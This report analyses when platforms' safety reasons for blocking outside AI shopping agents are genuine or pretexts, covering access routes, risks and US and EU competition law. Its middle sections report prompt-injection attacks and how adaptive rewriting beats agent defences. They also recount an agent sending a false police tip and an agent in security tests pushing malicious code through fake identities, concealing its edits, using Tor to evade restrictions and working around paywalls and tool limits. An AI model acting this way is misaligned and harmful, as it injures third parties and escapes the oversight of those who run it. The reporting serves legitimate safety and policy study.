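# Judging safety claims when platforms block outside AI agents

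## How outside AI agents reach a platform and how platforms block them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages. To do this, it usually has to work inside a platform, which is a service owned by another company, such as an online shop, a messaging app or a phone's operating system. The platform's owner can admit the agent or block it. Many platforms now block outside agents, meaning those made by other companies, and often give safety as the reason. Some of the dangers are real, but several of these platforms also sell their own agents, so regulators and courts have to work out when safety justifies a block and when it is a pretext.

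A user might ask an agent to reorder the same pack of dishwasher tablets from an online shop where the user has an account with a saved address and bank card. The agent has to reach the shop, get into the account, find the old order, fill the cart and pay. Companies already sell agents that do this. In a January 2026 demonstration reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Parisa Tabriz, the Google vice president responsible for Chrome, had the browser's agent reorder a gray jacket. The agent asked permission to sign in, found the jacket, put it in the cart and completed the purchase while Tabriz worked in another tab.

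An outside AI agent runs in a loop in which it reads the current page, picks an action, carries it out, and then reads the page again. Some agents work from screenshots, others from the page's underlying code, and others from the labels that web pages carry for screen readers (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Agent Are You?*). An agent that works from the code may read text that no human visitor would see.

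### Four routes to the account

The agent can reach the tablets in four ways, which differ in what the shop can see and in who holds the login.

Some agents run in the user's own browser, either as an extension or as part of a browser that the agent's maker supplies, such as Comet from the AI company Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a court filing by the digital rights group EFF in support of Perplexity, describes Comet as having three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The browser fetches a page from a shop's site and is the only part that contacts the shop. The assistant sends the user's instruction and some information about the page to Perplexity's servers, where the AI systems work out the next step.

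On this route, EFF explains, the password stays on the user's device, as does the cookie, the string of characters the shop uses to recognise a returning customer. Google's password manager signs the user in without sharing the password with Gemini, Google's AI model, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. But the agent's maker still receives any part of the page the agent sends it, which could include past orders if the user or the agent has opened them.

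To the shop, the agent's request looks much like the customer's own, because it comes from a home internet connection, through a common browser, with a valid cookie. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether a website can still detect the agent. They built a dummy website, sent seven agents through it a thousand times each to book flights, shop and post in a forum, and had 56 students do the same tasks. The browser's technical details helped little, because several agents shared them. Behaviour helped much more, because agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such habits detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot filter of Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to screen their traffic, detected one. The students all came from one university and the site was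 artificial, so the study shows that detection is possible more than it shows how well detection would work on a busy shop. Agents may also learn to move the mouse like people.

Some agents, including ChatGPT's cloud browser and Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, use a browser that runs on the agent maker's servers. They can keep working after the user closes their laptop. Sites receive the requests from a company's computers instead of the customer's home, and the agent's maker largely decides what else the site learns. OpenAI adds a cryptographic signature to each request so that a site can verify that the visitor is ChatGPT and then admit or block it, as described in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Google gives its hosted agents a recognisable name and publishes their network addresses. Hosted agents generally ignore robots.txt, a file listing the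 pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid, on the ground that a user asked for the visit.

With a cloud browser, the company's computers hold the user's login, though companies differ in how much they keep. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a form that goes directly to the remote browser, the model cannot see it, and OpenAI does not store it. But the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's machine for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and a live session gives access to the account about as well as a password does. Meta also stores the credentials. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual computer for each user, with a secure store from which the agent can use a password without seeing it. Amazon has complained that Muse captures its customers' credentials, which TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping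 AI agent* (2026) took to contradict Meta in part. The two accounts can both be true, because a password the model cannot read is still stored on a computer that Meta runs.

An agent can reach a platform through its official application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the platform's owner has chosen to accept from other companies' software. The agent sends the shop a structured message, roughly "add this product to this customer's cart", and gets a structured answer, without loading any web pages. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol standardises how agents deal with product listings, carts and checkouts, according to Techlicious. The Model Context Protocol, a more general standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, began at the AI company Anthropic, which has since donated it to a foundation.

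The platform sees most on this route because it can require every caller to identify itself. It also controls the login. Typically the user signs in with the platform, which then gives the agent a token, a limited pass that covers certain actions and that the user or the platform can cancel. OpenAI advises its users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser when an app supports the task. But the agent can do only what the platform's owner has built. If the shop has no "reorder" function, or doesn't offer it to the company that runs the agent, the agent can't reorder the tablets this way.

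**The phone's operating system.** The shop's app is already on the user's phone and signed in, so an agent that can operate the app needs no password. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes two Android mechanisms for this. App Functions lets an app's developer offer particular tasks, such as sending a message. Computer Control lets an agent imitate a user and operate the app in a separate virtual window while the real user does something else. The shop presumably sees its app behaving more or less normally. The operating system's maker has the full view and decides which agents get permission, so an agent on this route has to satisfy both the shop and that company.

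The route an agent takes to a platform already matters legally. In August 2026 a US appeals court sided with Perplexity against Amazon at an early stage of their lawsuit, largely because Perplexity's Comet browser works from the user's own computer. The law firm WSGR concluded that agent makers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. That advice favours the route that makes it hardest for a shop to tell an agent from a customer, which is awkward for anyone who wants agents to identify themselves.

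### How platforms block

A block is any measure that keeps an outside agent from working. The easiest to adopt is a contract clause. eBay's user agreement now prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models that place orders without human review, as Apetrei (2026) reported in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*. Such a clause stops only the people who obey it, and its main use is to give the platform grounds for taking other measures.

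Platforms usually block outside agents by looking for signs of automated traffic and refusing that traffic. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant this way on 20 September 2026, after asking Meta to exclude Amazon from the agent. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Muse users who try to shop there now see a pop-up explaining that the agent is not authorised.

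Platforms sometimes block agents without notice. Muse had been sending one eBay customer a daily list of watches for some weeks when it lost access to the site. eBay told reporters that it had no blanket ban and that it blocks unauthorised scraping (the bulk copying of pages), but it did not explain why Muse had lost access. The block may have been an accident, since filters do mistake agents for scrapers, as Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. An unexplained block is hard to challenge because there is no stated reason to test.

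A platform that controls an interface or a permission can block outside agents by withholding it. Google, for example, has reserved Android's Computer Control for its own services, such as Gemini, and will have to open it under a July 2026 decision of the European Commission. Ad blockers are an older precedent, since they also promised to act for the user inside other companies' services. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a platform change that substantially reduced what content-blocking browser extensions could do, without banning them.

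Fees can also block agents. Cloudflare offers "pay per crawl", which lets a website charge AI bots for the pages they fetch. It grew out of publishers' complaints about bots that take their content and send no readers back, and for those bots the fee is an ordinary price. But an agent that loads thirty pages to reorder one pack of tablets would owe thirty fees, and a charge that a search company would barely notice could make the errand pointless. The site also has to detect a bot before it can bill it, so fees have all the weaknesses of detection.

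Platforms also try to block agents through the courts. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity had declined to give its Comet browser a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon won an injunction in March 2026 but lost it on appeal in August.

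### The platform's conflict of interest

The platform is best placed to see the risk because it has the server logs, fraud reports and refund claims, but outsiders can't easily check the conclusions it draws from them. In October 2026 reporters found that Muse could tie up items on The RealReal, a second-hand fashion site, by repeatedly adding them to a cart, a kind of harm that is easiest for the platform itself to see. The site updated its bot defences after the report.

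The same platform may also have commercial reasons to block the agent. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus. Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity argued to the appeals court that Amazon wanted to hold back a competitor so that it could push its own AI products and "bombard" shoppers with advertising. Perplexity is a party to the case, but Amazon does earn a lot from advertising. TechSpot puts its advertising revenue for last year at $68 billion, around a tenth of its total revenue. An agent that reorders dishwasher tablets from an old order skips the sponsored listings that a person would scroll past and might buy from.

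In advertising, too, it can be hard to separate a legitimate cost from a self-interested one. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon argued in its suit that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad impressions before it charges advertisers. That cost is real, and charging advertisers for views by software would be wrong. But the filtering protects advertisers and Amazon's ad business, not the shopper, so it is weak support for a claim about user safety.

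Fraud is different again, because the platform's interest partly matches the user's. If an agent buys the wrong thing, or a thief gets into an account through one, the shop is likely to face the refund claim. Agent makers are reluctant to cover these losses. Google, for example, tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. A shop can therefore be sincere about the danger and still block too much, because it bears part of the loss when an agent goes wrong but gets little of the benefit when the agent saves its user time or finds a cheaper product elsewhere.

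*Delegation Rights* (2026) adds a longer-term motive: banning all agents, even those that users have authorised, may protect the platform from new intermediaries between it and its customers. The companies that want to become those intermediaries also have interests. Meta, for example, would like people to start their shopping with it, which gives it a strong reason to play down the risks of Muse.

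Retailers do not agree on how dangerous outside agents are. Amazon blocks them entirely, Target allows them in some cases, and Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' shops, has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. Shopify earns its money from merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it still benefits when an agent makes the purchase. None of this proves that Amazon's reasons are false. A company can have both a commercial motive and a sound safety reason, and most of the hard disputes involve both.

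Interoperability is one of three legal concepts that apply to this conflict. It means that one company's product can work with another company's product, using the same functions that the second company's own products use. On Android, it would mean that a rival assistant can order from a supermarket's app in the background as Gemini can, without a fee and without extra hurdles for the user.

A gatekeeper is a large platform company that the European Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU regulation that places a fixed list of duties on such companies. Designation depends mainly on size, and one threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duties apply whether or not the company has done anything wrong.

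Under ordinary competition law, a company is dominant when it has enough market power to set its terms without much regard for competitors or customers. Holding that power is lawful, but using it to shut out rivals may not be, and an authority has to prove both the power and the abuse in each case.

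## The safety risks of outside agents

A platform makes a safety claim when it says that blocking an outside agent protects users or systems from a security, privacy or misuse risk, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse. To judge the claim, an outsider needs to know how the risk arises, whom it harms and whether the block reduces it. It also matters whether the platform's own agent poses the same risk.

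Someone who lets an agent into their own shopping account may lose money or privacy, but can decide that the saved time is worth the risk. A seller whose stock the agent ties up has made no such decision, and neither has a friend who receives a message the agent wrote. The user's consent can therefore justify risks to the user but not risks to others. In practice these risks overlap, since an inbox contains other people's messages and a shop may end up refunding a purchase that the user regrets. Consent also counts for less when the user has little idea how large the risk is, as is true of most users of AI agents.

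### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file, often hidden from human readers, that an AI agent mistakes for instructions and follows. It works because an AI model receives the user's request and the page's content as the same kind of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A seller might plant a line in a listing to steer agents towards an expensive brand of dishwasher tablets, or a criminal might try to make an agent hand over the user's details.

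People already plant such text on ordinary websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models voted on each page, and their votes identified 58,036 pages containing an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Common instructions posed as policy updates or verification requests, or tried to override the user's preferences. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, so the agent was presumably Comet. They therefore have unusually good data, but also a commercial interest in the product.

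The researchers then measured how often such text succeeds. They set up 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a sealed test environment with made-up private data, and ran seven AI models as agents. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, other AI models rewrote it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all. Some attacks only required the agent to give the user a false answer, while others required it to change something, which is closer to making a purchase or sending a message. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

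| Model running the agent | Injection as found | After rewriting, all goals | After rewriting, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2.1 | 31 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.5 | 65 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.6 | 79 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2.9 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 4.0 | 94 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95 | 90 |
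| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95 | 91 |

Anyone who tests only with fixed attacks will therefore conclude that the problem is nearly solved. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of zero for hand-made attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The samples were small, with one round of 16 valid attempts per model. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all 16 attempts in about a fifth of such rounds. Still, the result is roughly consistent with the "as found" column.

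That column is a fair guide to the risk from injections an agent meets by chance, but the rewritten figures are a better guide to the risk from a determined attacker. The author of a hostile page isn't told why an agent ignored it, but can sign up for the same agent and practise on it in private, where 64 attempts is not many.

The risk also depends heavily on the model. Rewritten attacks that needed the agent to change something succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% of the time against Kimi K2, so a platform that blocks every outside agent because of prompt injection treats very different risks as equal. The researchers did not test the rewritten attacks on the newest models in their paper, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* attributes the resistance to a model's training, because removing defensive instructions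 from the prompt made no difference. If that is right, an agent maker can't protect a vulnerable model just by adding such instructions.

Agent makers can add defences around the model, such as a filter that scans each page or a second model that checks each action before the agent takes it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested such defences against an attacker who knows how they work and gets up to ten rounds of feedback. The attacker controlled a pop-up on imitations of ten real websites, including Amazon and Walmart. An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the harmful act, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before any alarm went off. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, both across ten defence set-ups with agents that see only screenshots and across eleven with agents that also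 get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Attacks that worked on one agent also carried over to others without further work.

These are harsh conditions. A real attacker may not know which defence an agent uses, and would first have to get a pop-up onto the page, which a shop can make difficult by vetting its advertisers. The 92% is the success rate of a well-informed attacker whose pop-up is already on the page, not the chance that a shopping trip goes wrong.

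Stricter filters can also stop agents on harmless pages. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model at spotting injections, but it raised a false alarm on 14 to 15% of harmless pages. If those alarms fell at random, an agent that stopped at each one would finish a ten-page errand only about one time in five. A small detector that the researchers trained for the purpose raised false alarms on only 1 to 7% of pages, though they tested it on the same kind of pages they had trained it on. They also found that a model can recognize an attack and still follow it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked separately.

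In 2025 researchers reported that the Comet browser could take instructions from text too faint for a person to notice in a screenshot, which Zhang and colleagues cite among the early examples. A fix for faint text blocks one method of attack, but the 2026 results suggest that attackers who can revise their text will usually find another. Perplexity's later work on detectors is a more general response, but any attack a detector misses could still succeed.

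An injection usually harms the user, whose money or data is stolen, but it can also harm others, for example if a hijacked agent messages the user's contacts. A block reduces the harm on the platform that imposes it. If a shop keeps an agent out, an injection in the user's email can't make that agent spend money in the shop. But the user's inbox and bank account remain as exposed as before.

The platform's own agent generally has the same weakness, because it reads the same listings and reviews. Google's agent runs on Gemini, and most of the rewritten attacks succeeded against both Gemini models in the table. Google may well put protections around its products that the bare models in the sandbox lacked, but so may its competitors. An agent that can act only inside one shop is safer in one respect, since it has fewer places to send stolen data. The shop can also remove injected text from its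 pages before its own agent reads them, but it could do that for everybody, and it is arguably responsible for the injected text in its listings and advertisements.

### Exposure of logins and personal data

When agents send account data to their makers' servers, or keep signed-in sessions there, the main danger is that a single break-in could expose a great many people's accounts, rather than the one person's accounts a thief would get from a home computer. The company may also keep or use more of the data than its users expect.

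Anyone with a sandbox can measure prompt injection, but outsiders can't measure the risk that an agent's maker will mishandle user data, because that depends on how the company stores data and who inside it has access. So a platform that raises this risk is often guessing, and the agent maker's reassurance is hard to check. Amazon and Meta's disagreement over how Muse handles passwords is an example.

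Most of the harm from a leaked shopping account would fall on the user, who can consent to the risk. A messaging account is different because it also contains what other people wrote. A woman who writes to her brother about an illness has agreed to tell him, but probably hasn't thought about the company whose agent reads his messages. Even without an agent, he could occasionally show a message to a friend or copy it into an email, but the agent routinely transfers all his messages to the company.

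Blocking agents works well against this risk, since an agent without access has no data to send. But a user who can't connect an agent through an official API with a limited token may switch to a browser agent that uses their full login and is harder for the platform to detect.

Here a shop's own agent has an advantage over an outside one. The shop already holds the order history and card details, so its agent exposes little that is new. But when a phone maker's assistant operates a supermarket's app, the phone maker may learn things about the user's shopping that it did not know before. Apple (2026), objecting to EU plans to open Android to rival assistants, argued that users trust the maker of an operating system to protect them and that app developers lack the same incentive. That may be true on average, but an operating system maker would be expected to argue it.

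### Wrong purchases and unwanted messages

Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. An agent might reorder the wrong size of dishwasher tablets because the listing has changed, or sign the user up for a monthly delivery when the user wanted a single pack. The user loses some money or time, the shop handles the return and the seller may pay for the postage. Consent covers the user's own losses reasonably well, since people accept similar risks when they send a teenager to the supermarket.

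Messages are a greater worry, because the person who receives one has not consented to anything. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was about a killing and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

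According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from signing in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions is likely to leave something out, and ordinary users give their agents much vaguer instructions than Anthropic did. But most ordinary users will also ask for something definite, which leaves an agent less room to invent a task for itself.

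In this case a spam filter prevented the harm without anyone needing to know whether the sender was an AI agent. This is some evidence that a site can protect people from unwanted messages by judging the messages. A block on agents would also have worked if the site had detected the agent, but it might not have.

A platform's own agent can misread a request as easily as an outside agent can. But the platform can fix its own agent's mistakes more easily, because it can see what the agent did and cancel an order before it ships. With an outside agent, it may have to work out what happened from its logs. This is mostly a reason to get outside agents to identify themselves and keep records.

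### Server load

A person who wants a particular second-hand watch looks at the listings once or twice a day. An agent with the same job might look every hour, and a million such agents would load 24 million pages a day. The platform pays for the extra traffic, and if its servers slow down, other customers suffer. The risk falls almost entirely on others, so the user's consent is irrelevant.

Blocking outside agents removes the traffic they cause, but limiting how often each agent may load a page would remove most of it and let the agents that cause no trouble keep operating. The platform's own agent can query the platform's database directly instead of loading whole pages. The platform could let other companies' agents do the same through an API, which would probably cost less than serving them pages designed for people.

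The claim that outside agents add to server load is also the easiest of these to prove, because the platform can count the requests. If it complains about load without giving figures, outsiders have good reason to wonder why.

### Fraud and fake accounts

Criminals were opening fake accounts and testing stolen cards long before AI agents existed. Agents make this easier, since one person can now run many accounts that each write plausible messages. Most victims are third parties, such as sellers, cardholders and customers who believe fake reviews.

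An agent can also create fake accounts without a criminal directing it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in July 2026. AISI was measuring the hacking skills of seven models by setting them challenges on simulated computer networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, which attempted 43 in total.

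In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

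GitHub's terms already prohibited some of what the agent did. The agent also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions. It would have broken a rule against outside agents too. Criminals would also ignore such a rule, and they don't identify their software. A shop that blocks a well-known shopping assistant with recognisable traffic therefore loses mostly honest customers and barely hinders fraudsters.

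A better argument for the platform is that a site that admits no software can treat every sign of automation as suspicious. Once it admits some agents, it has to tell good automation from bad, which is harder and lets fraudsters pose as legitimate agents. How much harder depends on whether honest agents reliably identify themselves. ChatGPT's cloud browser does so with its signature, but Comet declined to.

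A platform's own agent is less useful to a fraudster than an outside agent, because it works only through accounts the platform has already checked and the platform can watch everything it does. But it offers little protection against stolen logins, since a thief who signs in with someone else's password can use the platform's agent as easily as its search box.

### Agents that work around a restriction

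Mythos 5 created its fake accounts to get around an obstacle. Anthropic calls this "persistence", which it defines as a case in which the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This risk is the most directly relevant to blocks, because a block is a restriction.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that a website provided only with a token or for a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of their page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until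 it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Paywalled data is a difficult case for platforms that rely on fees to keep agents out. A request to stay away or pay first works only if the agent cooperates. A technical barrier is stronger, but a determined agent may look for a way around it too.

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack. During the incident the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it had made this mistake. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation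 with no internet access.

With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its justifications were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which many human programmers also keep.

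Six of the seven models that the researchers compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all made by Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

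This means that an agent's good answers about what it would do give a platform only weak evidence of how it will act. Monitoring by the agent's maker may not be reliable evidence either. The researchers cite an earlier incident, which Anthropic itself analysed, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

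When an agent bypasses a restriction, the harm falls mainly on the owner of the restricted system and the people that system protects, and the user may never find out. A platform's own agent can also have a tendency to bypass restrictions, because the tendency comes from the model rather than the company that deploys it. This seldom shows on the company's own platform, where the agent already has the permissions it needs, so good behavior there is weak evidence of how the agent would act on other sites.

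### From test incidents to ordinary use

These incidents happened in hacking tests, not while customers were using shopping agents. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI reported no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but said it could not yet tell how likely it is there. In September, Anthropic said the misbehaviour in earlier incidents in its own hacking tests was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing the model to conduct a cyberattack.

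That seems right about supply-chain attacks on programmers. An agent reordering dishwasher tablets has no reason to plant malicious code, and its maker will normally have left the safety filters on. It seems less right about persistence in general. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was performing small tasks on web pages, which is close to what consumer agents do, rather than doing a hacking exercise. Some of the cases Anthropic disclosed also came from its staff's own use of Claude.

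Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing the test results just because the models took the tests for a simulation. Some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are doing real work for real users, so a model that behaves badly whenever it takes its situation for a simulation could also behave badly in real use.

These incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Nine runs out of 43 is a high proportion, but it describes one model on one kind of task with its filters off. The October disclosures omit the total number of tasks, so nobody can tell whether they represent one action in a thousand or one in ten million. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that relies mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. Public incidents also come disproportionately from organisations that look for them and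 publish what they find, so Anthropic's long list of disclosures is poor evidence that its models are worse than those of a company that discloses nothing.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can ignore limits, so platforms need barriers that don't depend on an agent's good behaviour. But a platform that uses the incidents to justify a block has little evidence about any particular shopping agent. It could get better evidence by comparing the share of that agent's orders that end in a refund or a fraud report with the share for orders that customers place by hand.

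## What makes a safety reason a pretext

Suppose a shop did compare the orders that agents place with the orders that customers place by hand, and found that the agents' orders ended in fraud reports three times as often. The shop would then have shown that it has a problem. It would not have shown that blocking every outside agent is the right answer, or that fraud is why it blocked them. The sentence "we block agents for safety" contains four separate claims:

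1. The risk is real.
2. The block reduces the risk.
3. No less restrictive measure, meaning one that excludes fewer agents, would protect users about as well.
4. The risk is why the platform acted.

A platform can be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. A block meant to relieve the servers may fail on the third claim, since limiting page loads would provide most of the same relief. A block meant to stop fraud may fail on the second, since fraudsters disguise their software. In both cases the people who imposed the block may honestly believe it was necessary.

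People use "pretext" in two senses. In the strict sense, a pretext is a reason that did not lead the platform to act, so only the claim about motive is false. In the looser sense, it is a reason that does not justify the block, whatever the platform believed. For example, a security team that reads about hidden instructions in product listings might block all agents out of sincere fear, even though asking customers to confirm each payment would have dealt with most of the danger.

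A pretext can also be a valid safety reason. An executive who wants to protect advertising revenue might order a block and ask the security team to find a reason for it, and the team might find a good one. The stated reason would then be a pretext in the strict sense, but the block would still make customers safer.

### Two shops with the same block

Two hypothetical online shops of the same size have the same fraud figures, have read the same studies of prompt injection, and block every outside agent on the same day. Only the first sells its own shopping agent. Hidden text in a listing is equally dangerous in both shops, and a block stops just as much of it in each, so selling an agent is not enough reason to make only the first shop lift its block.

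There are still two reasons to treat the shops differently, and neither depends on knowing the managers' motives. First, the harm to competition differs. The second shop's customers go back to ordering by hand, while the first shop's customers have one agent left to choose, and its maker no longer has to compete for them. The same gain in safety might outweigh the smaller harm but not the larger one. Second, the first shop's own agent reads the same listings and the shop considers it safe enough to sell, so the shop evidently knows some way to run an agent there at a tolerable risk. Unless that way depends on something other companies can't have, the shop could probably let them use it.

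Those differences would disappear if the first shop's agent only answered questions about products and couldn't buy anything, and if both blocks harmed customers equally. A court that had seen all the evidence should then probably treat the two shops the same way, because making only the first admit outside agents would expose its customers to fraud in order to make a point about the shop's character.

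The thought experiment is weak where it assumes "the same evidence". A court sees only what each shop chooses to show and what the other side can force it to hand over, and the first shop has more to gain from leaving things out. There is reason to suspect the second shop too, since it may earn a lot from advertising or have sold exclusive access to one agent maker.

### The US sequence

A small shop can generally refuse to deal with an agent maker without justifying itself to a competition court. For companies with a lot of market power, US and EU law treat the four claims differently, mainly in who has to prove them.

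The leading US example involves Kodak, which sold photocopiers, spare parts and repairs. In the early 1980s independent firms began to repair Kodak's machines for substantially less than Kodak charged. In 1985 and 1986 Kodak stopped selling parts to customers who used those firms, and it got the factories that made its parts to stop supplying the independents too. Its main justification, similar to what platforms now say about agents, was that it wanted to maintain the quality of service and that customers would blame Kodak when somebody else's bad repair broke a machine.

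In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak said it refused to sell parts to independent repair companies because customers would blame Kodak for those companies' bad repairs. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed to two inconsistencies that cast doubt on whether this was Kodak's real reason. Kodak still sold parts to customers who did their own repairs, although they were just as likely to blame Kodak when they botched the job. Kodak had also argued that its customers were sophisticated enough to work out the lifetime cost of a copier before buying it, which made it less plausible that they couldn't tell a bad repair from a bad machine. The Court also doubted Kodak's second reason, the cost of keeping parts in stock, since machines presumably break down at the same rate whoever repairs them. A lower court had raised a separate objection to the quality reason, that Kodak could have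 protected quality by less restrictive means.

Kodak had asked to win without a trial. The justices held by six votes to three that a jury could reasonably disbelieve Kodak's reasons, but they did not decide whether those reasons were pretexts. A jury later found that Kodak had broken the law, and an appeals court upheld that verdict in 1997. By then Kodak was also citing its patents to justify the policy. Its own parts manager had testified that patents had not crossed his mind when the policy began, which is very direct evidence of a strict pretext.

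In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), another appeals court set out the steps. The challenger must first show that the conduct harmed competition, not just one competitor. The monopolist may then offer a justification that is not a pretext. If it offers one, the challenger must rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Hylton (2015), in *Microsoft after Fifteen Years*, expected the ruling to grow in importance, in part because it laid the groundwork for cases against technology companies in other countries.

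Two of Microsoft's design choices had opposite outcomes under this sequence. Microsoft had made its browser, Internet Explorer, hard to remove from Windows. It defended this choice only with general remarks about the benefits of integration, and it lost. Windows also sometimes opened Internet Explorer even for users who had chosen a different browser. Microsoft defended this with specific technical reasons, such as Windows features that the rival browser could not run, and it won the point because the government didn't answer them. A platform that can name the function an agent would break is thus in a much better position than one that talks about trust.

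Under US law, the challenger has to do most of the work of disputing the platform's reason, using facts that the platform largely holds. The challenger's main help is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff. In the Kodak case, the repair firms had only one set of written questions, one request for documents and six interviews under oath before the trial judge first ruled for Kodak.

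Since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), US courts have been very reluctant to hold that a company broke antitrust law by refusing to deal with a rival, especially when the two had never done business together. A platform that has always kept agents out may therefore win an antitrust case before the court examines its safety reason.

### The EU burden of proof

Article 102 of the main EU treaty on the single market prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. A competition authority has to show that a block distorts competition. The company can then argue that the block is objectively justified, but it has to prove this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) explain that a dominant company is well placed to know whether a justification exists and to demonstrate it. Vague or theoretical claims are not enough, nor are claims based only on the company's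 commercial interests. Protecting the security of its own services is a legitimate aim, but the defence fails if a measure less harmful to competition would achieve the same thing.

A dominant platform in the EU has to prove that the risk is real, that the block reduces it and that no milder measure would be enough. Motive matters less. The authority doesn't have to prove that the company meant to exclude anyone, and good intentions don't justify a block that fails those tests. But evidence of a plan to exclude rivals still counts against the company.

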